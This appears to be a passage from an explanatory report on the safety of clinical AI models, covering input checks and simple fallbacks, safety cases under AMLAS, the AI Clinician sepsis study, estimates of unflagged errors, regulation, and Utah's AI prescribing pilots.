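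The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, and those who saw the formula corrected the model's errors better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

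Doctors know more about patients than these participants knew about apartments, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiments still suggest that a readable model mainly helps the people who check it before use, and that users benefit more from a message that a case is unusual, which software can produce by checking the inputs.

### Complex models with a simple fallback

An input check can trigger a switch to a simpler system as well as display a message. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which engineers developed for machines such as aircraft. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A small monitoring program switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller before the machine reaches a state from which the simple controller could not recover. Errors in the complex controller then don't endanger the machine,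 provided that the monitor and the simple controller work.

Chemists use a related idea when they predict from a chemical's structure whether it is toxic. In 2004 the OECD's member countries agreed that such a model should have a defined applicability domain, meaning the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. For chemicals outside this domain, a laboratory test can replace the prediction.

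The simplest domain is a list of ranges. If the training chemicals weighed between 100 and 500 units, the software rejects one that weighs 700. Separate ranges miss unusual combinations, though. If all the heavy training chemicals dissolved in fat, a heavy one that dissolves in water could pass every check. A measure called leverage can catch it:

h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x

The vector x lists the new chemical's properties, and the matrix X lists those of all the training chemicals. Chemists often reject a chemical if its leverage h exceeds 3p ÷ n, where p is the number of coefficients in the model and n is the number of training chemicals. With 5 coefficients and 100 chemicals, the limit is 0.15. Leverage is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, but here it uses properties a chemist can name instead of features a network has learned.

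A hospital could combine eCART and NEWS2 in a similar way:

1. Software checks that the patient is at least 18, the youngest age in eCART's training data, that the main vital signs are recent, and that every value is within the range seen in training.
2. If the case passes, the software shows eCART's score.
3. If it fails, the software hides eCART's score, and a nurse takes new measurements and works out NEWS2.
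4. If NEWS2 doesn't apply either, the software calls a clinician.

The software would score a 17-year-old with NEWS2 and send a 12-year-old straight to a clinician. Because it enforces the limits, staff can't overlook them as they did in the coroners' cases.

The check on recent measurements matters because eCARTv5 fills most gaps with the last known value. If nobody has counted a patient's breaths since the morning, the evening score may look current but rely on the morning count. eCARTv5 had its lowest AUROC (0.807) in the health system with the most gaps in its breathing records, although other differences between the health systems may have contributed.

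This design would be weaker than the original Simplex. Engineers can use an aircraft's equations to calculate when the simple controller can still recover, but nobody has such equations for a patient or has proved that NEWS2 is safe. Both scores also depend on the same vital signs, so a faulty oxygen sensor could make both wrong. The fallback would mostly be used for unusual patients, for whom a hospital has the fewest test cases. Switching to it could make matters worse for some of them, such as obstetric patients. Churpek and colleagues found that eCARTv5 worked especially well on this group, with an AUROC of 0.909, while the rules for NEWS2 exclude pregnancy.

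### Edge cases that pass an input check

An input check only compares recorded values with allowed ranges, so it would accept a pulse of 88 typed instead of 118. It would also accept the pacemaker patient's X-ray, because the fact that mattered was not in the image. A rare disease can produce the same measurements as a common one. The malignant skin lesions that looked benign would probably have passed most checks on size, brightness and shape.

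The pneumonia patient with rising oxygen needs would also pass a range check, since each value is common on a hospital ward. A patient with asthma would pass too, because asthma was well represented in the training data. The danger there came from how treatment had affected the recorded outcomes, which a check on input ranges cannot detect.

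## Building a safety case from this evidence

Every warning and safeguard examined so far misses some errors, so a hospital has to judge whether several of them together make a model safe enough to use. Engineers in other dangerous industries make this judgment with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, and that railways and offshore oil producers followed after disasters of their own. The regulator sets a goal, and the company running the system has to show how it meets that goal.

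### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a company claims that its software finds at least 90% of the pneumothoraces at one hospital. Its evidence is a test in which the software found 470 of 500. Its argument is that the test patients resemble the hospital's patients, so the software should do about as well there.

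A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A critic might point out that 80% of the test patients already had a chest drain, as in the test set that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined. The figure of 470 is still correct, but it is weak evidence about untreated patients. The company can answer the defeater by testing the software separately on patients without drains, or it can narrow its claim to treated patients. Narrowing the claim also narrows the operating scope, the written statement of the cases for which hospitals may use the software.

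### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers who wait until a model is finished may find that they never collected the evidence they need. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, builds the safety case alongside the model. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, illustrate its six stages with software that recognizes stop signs for a self-driving car:

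1. Define the scope. Safety engineers work out what the software must do to keep the car safe. Here it must detect a stop sign in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
2. Turn this into requirements for the model. It has to reach 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, and keep to that in rain, fog and glare and when signs are damaged or partly hidden.
3. Collect data that are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. If the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, the team removes signs that British roads don't have.
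4. Train the model, and record the reason for each design choice.
5. Verify the model on data that its developers have not used. These data deliberately contain too many hard cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.
6. Deploy the model. The team repeats the tests on the car's own hardware and then monitors whether its assumptions still hold.

A problem at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. This happened with software for diagnosing prostate cancer. Its users discovered that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue as cancerous, a hazard the original analysis had missed.

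The fifth stage is the most useful for edge cases, but it can include only those someone has thought of. Monitoring might find the others, but a hospital often learns the right diagnosis much later, if at all. Paterson and colleagues list monitoring among the open questions. They also note that AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labeled examples, not for large language models.

Medical companies have tended not to explain how accuracy relates to safety. For *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) held workshops with two manufacturers, one of which makes software that helps radiologists read mammograms. Both judged safety mostly by performance metrics, and the mammogram company said it was hard to separate better performance from better safety.

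NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns against relying on a high average score, which is poor evidence that a model can identify a rare condition if the data set contains too few patients who have it. The guidance also calls for manufacturers to set a data drift requirement that a model either still make predictions on unfamiliar data or flag a safety warning. The research on distance measures shows that this requirement is hard to meet.

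### The AI Clinician

One of the few published medical examples concerns sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses are hard to judge. The AI Clinician, a system that suggests these doses, learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. For every four hours of a patient's stay, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states and suggests a dose of each treatment. It would presumably assign even a very unusual patient to one of these states.

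Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied parts of AMLAS to this system. They used expert opinion and earlier research to define four hazards, each a clear case of too much or too little treatment. They then searched 984,269 recorded decision points for situations where each hazard could arise, and checked what the clinicians had done.

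| Hazard | Decision points at risk | Clinicians made the unsafe decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the veins near the heart, but no fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid, but the maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

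The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe recommendations than the clinicians for three of the hazards. The difference was not statistically significant for the hazard with only 661 decision points.

The system had originally received a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when the patient died. The researchers then added a penalty of 30 points for every decision that matched one of the hazards and retrained the system.

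| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% |

The retrained system made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians. But these counts come from the training data, and the researchers used the same four hazards to set the penalties and to test the system. The result therefore shows that the penalty worked, but is much weaker evidence that the system is safe in other ways. Even after retraining, about one in 52 recommendations was unsafe by the researchers' own definition, and the study did not test any way to warn doctors about these. Festor and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the system's uncertainty.

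The comparison with clinicians also has problems. Clinicians probably made some of the "unsafe" decisions deliberately. For example, a patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. Others may concern dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The researchers tried to exclude these patients but think some remained.

Several parts of a full safety case are missing. The four hazards do not include other known dangers, such as giving large amounts of fluid to someone with heart failure. In this study, Festor and colleagues did not test the system on a ward or measure whether doctors would reject its bad suggestions. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

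### A small case for unusual patients

A hospital would also want to know how many errors get past its safeguards. Suppose it wants to support the claim "harmful unflagged errors are rare" for a diagnostic model with a confidence flag and a human reviewer. It starts with its unusual patients. Out of 100,000 cases:

1. 1% are unusual, which is 1,000 cases.
2. The model gets 40% of those wrong, which is 400 errors.
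3. The flag misses half of the errors, so 200 arrive without a warning.
4. Reviewers miss half of those 200, so 100 get through.

That is 1 case in 1,000. If reviewers catch nothing that the flag has passed, all 200 errors get through, or 1 case in 500. In general:

share that gets through = share unusual × error rate × share the flag misses × share of those that reviewers miss

Each of the four numbers needs its own evidence, and errors in them multiply. If the true values are 2%, 50%, 60% and 60%, about 1 case in 280 gets through, which is 3.6 times the original estimate.

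The calculation is cautious in treating every error as harmful, but it underestimates risk in two ways. It leaves out errors that the flag catches but a reviewer accepts anyway, as pathologists did with six cases of carcinoma that had low confidence scores. It also leaves out common cases. If the model gets 3% of the other 99,000 cases wrong and each safeguard again misses half, about 740 more errors get through. The hospital therefore has to limit its claim to unusual patients or build a separate argument for everyone else.

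Whether the errors count as rare also depends on whose risk the hospital considers. The 100 errors occur in 1 in 1,000 cases overall, but in 1 in 10 of the unusual cases.

### Why the two safeguards may fail together

Multiplying by one half twice is correct only if reviewers are as good at catching the errors the flag misses as the errors it catches. Suppose the hospital tests each safeguard separately on the 400 errors. The flag misses 200, and reviewers working without the flag also miss 200. The table shows three ways this could happen.

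| Reviewers miss, of the 200 errors the flag misses | Reviewers miss, of the 200 errors the flag catches | Errors both miss | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 80% | 20% | 160 | 1 in 625 |
| 100% | 0% | 200 | 1 in 500 |

The separate tests give the same results in all three rows, so they can't tell the hospital which row it is in.

There are two good reasons to expect a worse result than the one in the top row. A rare disease that looks like a common one can fool both the model and the doctor, and the malignant skin lesions that looked benign may be an example. The absence of a flag may also falsely reassure the reviewer, as a low NEWS2 score may have done in Nottingham.

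Reviewers are more independent of the model when they have information the model lacks, as the clinicians did in the pacemaker case. A hospital could encourage this by giving reviewers the full patient history and asking for their own diagnosis before they see the model's.

To measure the overlap, the hospital needs real errors that the flag missed. These occur in 200 of every 100,000 cases, so finding 50 of them means establishing the right diagnosis for about 25,000 patients. Planting errors takes less work, but the result may not hold for real ones.

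### What each kind of evidence can support

The hospital can choose among several kinds of evidence for the steps in its calculation. The table lists what each kind can support, which inputs it works for, and which defeaters to look for.

| Evidence | What it can support | For which inputs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | Some answers are more likely to be wrong than others | Inputs similar to the cases used to test the scores | Errors with high confidence; a threshold that no longer fits after a change of hospital or model |
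| Distance measures | An input is unlike the training data | Inputs whose features differ clearly from familiar ones | A rare disease with the same features as a common one; many harmless differences |
| Internal mechanisms | The model reached its answer in the usual way | Narrow tasks with known steps, or cases comparable to a trusted set | Usual steps applied to a wrong fact; a shortcut among the trusted cases |
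| Statistical bounds | The average error rate is below a stated limit | Cases from the same source as the calibration cases | A new scanner or a different mix of patients; errors concentrated in a small group |
| Human review | People catch some of the errors that reach them | Cases in which reviewers have other information and time to use it | Deference to the model; errors that look right to an expert |
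| Simple fallbacks | The system behaves predictably when the complex model is switched off | Inputs that a written check can recognize | Edge cases that pass the check; patients whom the fallback excludes; a faulty sensor that feeds both systems |

Two kinds of evidence strengthen a safety case most when they fail for different reasons. Softmax confidence and distance in a network's feature space are a weak combination for malignant lesions that look benign, because both depend on features that may not separate those lesions from benign ones. A biopsy result or an earlier photograph of the same lesion would add information that the network did not have.

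### Proposals for broader safety cases

AMLAS deals mainly with the model, while many of these defeaters concern the people and equipment around it. Habli and colleagues propose a larger structure, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, in which AMLAS supplies the part on single-purpose models. Other parts cover general-purpose models, the wider system in which the model works, and the ethics of using it.

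The ethical part includes a claim that no group carries only the risks of a system while others get the benefits. A hospital that reported 1 error in 1,000 would have to explain why 1 in 10 was acceptable for unusual patients, and what those patients gained in return. Habli and colleagues also treat people's freedom to disagree with an AI as a safety matter. If junior doctors don't dare to overrule the software, the hospital can't assume that they will catch half of the unflagged errors.

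Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, makes a narrower proposal, to put explanations of a model's output into the safety documents that the NHS already requires. The framework has five checkpoints:

- When developers look for hazards, a summary of the features that most influence the model can reveal unwanted dependencies.
- During testing, explanations of individual predictions can show whether the model's reasoning matches clinical expectations.
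- During clinical evaluation, clinicians judge whether they can understand the explanations.
- Before release, the safety case brings these findings together.
- After release, staff watch for changes in the explanations.

The idea is most convincing for finding hazards, because an expert with time to study a model might notice that it relies on chest drains. It is less convincing as evidence that clinicians will catch errors in daily use, since heat maps helped them little in experiments. Watching for changes in explanations after release doesn't require staff to know the right diagnoses, but explanations can also change for harmless reasons. Gigiu's worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so the framework has not yet been shown to catch real errors.

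Lee and colleagues focus on generative models and other systems whose abilities developers discover only after training. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence in safety cases for these systems and provide templates for common problems, including the lack of a reliable set of right answers. In that situation, developers can argue that the system is no worse than current practice, as Festor and colleagues did when they compared the AI Clinician with clinicians. This argument is only as strong as the baseline, and for two of the hazards, those clinicians made the unsafe decision in more than half of the relevant situations.

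Another template deals with updates. A hospital that builds a tool on a commercial language model may not control when the supplier changes the model, and a change could make all earlier measurements of the flag's misses out of date. Lee and colleagues propose linking the safety case's claims to live measurements and revising the case whenever the system changes. They tried this on software that evaluates bids for government contracts, not on a medical system.

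A hospital could combine all three, using the BIG argument to decide what the safety case must cover, Gigiu's checkpoints to look for shortcuts, and the update template to keep the numbers current. This would make the case more complete, but the estimate of unflagged errors would still depend on tests with real edge cases.

### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

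This criticism gained weight after a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people on board died, even though the aircraft had a safety case. Habli and colleagues cite the official review of the accident as a warning that safety cases can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. They also acknowledge critics' complaint that no robust evidence shows safety cases work as a form of regulation. Organizations adopt them because the idea seems sensible.

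Defenders reply that a good safety case makes its weak points easy to challenge. Its assumptions are written down, so an outsider can search for defeaters (reasons the argument might fail). The BIG argument also requires developers to justify their confidence in particular steps, such as the completeness of their list of hazards. In AMLAS, the people who collect the verification data work independently of the developers and try to make the model fail. Lee and colleagues propose adding an outside body to check each safety case and a registry to store the verified versions, so that oversight organizations can compare systems and trace changes.

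These replies describe how a careful team would work, but they don't show that teams under commercial pressure work that way. The AI Clinician's developers were among the people who chose the hazards, set the penalties and ran the tests. An independent group could have added a hazard, such as fluid overload in heart failure, and checked whether the retrained system had improved on that too.

A hospital can reduce the bias by deciding in advance which results would invalidate its claim. For example, it could commit to withdrawing the "1 in 1,000" figure if reviewers miss more than 60% of unflagged errors in a test. Without that commitment, a team that finds reviewers missed 70% will be tempted to explain the result away.

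### What regulators require

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that use it. As Gigiu explains, they require a log of hazards and the controls on them, a clinical safety case showing that the remaining risks are acceptable, and monitoring after release. Both standards were written for conventional software and don't define what evidence a manufacturer should give about a model's reasoning or about drift.

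US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The experiments on automation bias suggest that people may still miss errors even when they can review the basis. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't qualify, so the FDA regulates X-ray software as a device. Under separate FDA guidance, manufacturers can get certain future changes to a model authorized in advance. The FDA doesn't generally require a safety case, although it has recommended one for infusion pumps.

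The EU AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs outside assessment. The requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, suitable data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 13 requires instructions that describe a system's limitations and foreseeable circumstances that could affect its accuracy, which is close to a written operating scope. Article 14 requires providers to help the people who oversee a system stay aware of automation bias. These duties do not yet bind manufacturers of such devices. The original timetable would apply them from August 2027, and the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025.

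None of these rules sets a maximum rate of unflagged errors, so manufacturers and hospitals have to decide what "rare" means and defend their choice.

### Utah's acne pilot

When the evidence is still thin, a regulator can limit what a system does and relax those limits gradually. Utah took this approach in October 2026 with a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments. The pilot goes beyond decision support, because the AI issues the first prescription itself.

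*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the Utah pilot covers only topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months and allows the company to offer only the services described in its proposal. Under the agreement, the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's output causes. The agreement also states that Utah does not endorse the technology.

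*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a three-stage review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the decisions afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

These stages should reveal common errors quickly, but they test edge cases poorly. If 1% of patients are unusual, the first 100 will include one on average, and there is a 37% chance that they include none. Even 500 patients would include about five. For rare cases, the narrow scope is probably the better protection, since a wrong skin cream is usually less dangerous than a wrong heart drug. The remaining danger is that a different disease looks like acne and goes untreated.

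An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI renews existing prescriptions, led to a dispute over such cases. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the state had not consulted it and that every renewal needs a clinical assessment, for example to check for side effects and new drug interactions. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must pass complex cases and those with conflicting information to a physician. That rule depends on the AI detecting that a case is difficult, which it fails to do in a silent failure. Patients and pharmacists can also request a human review, but they would first have to suspect a problem.
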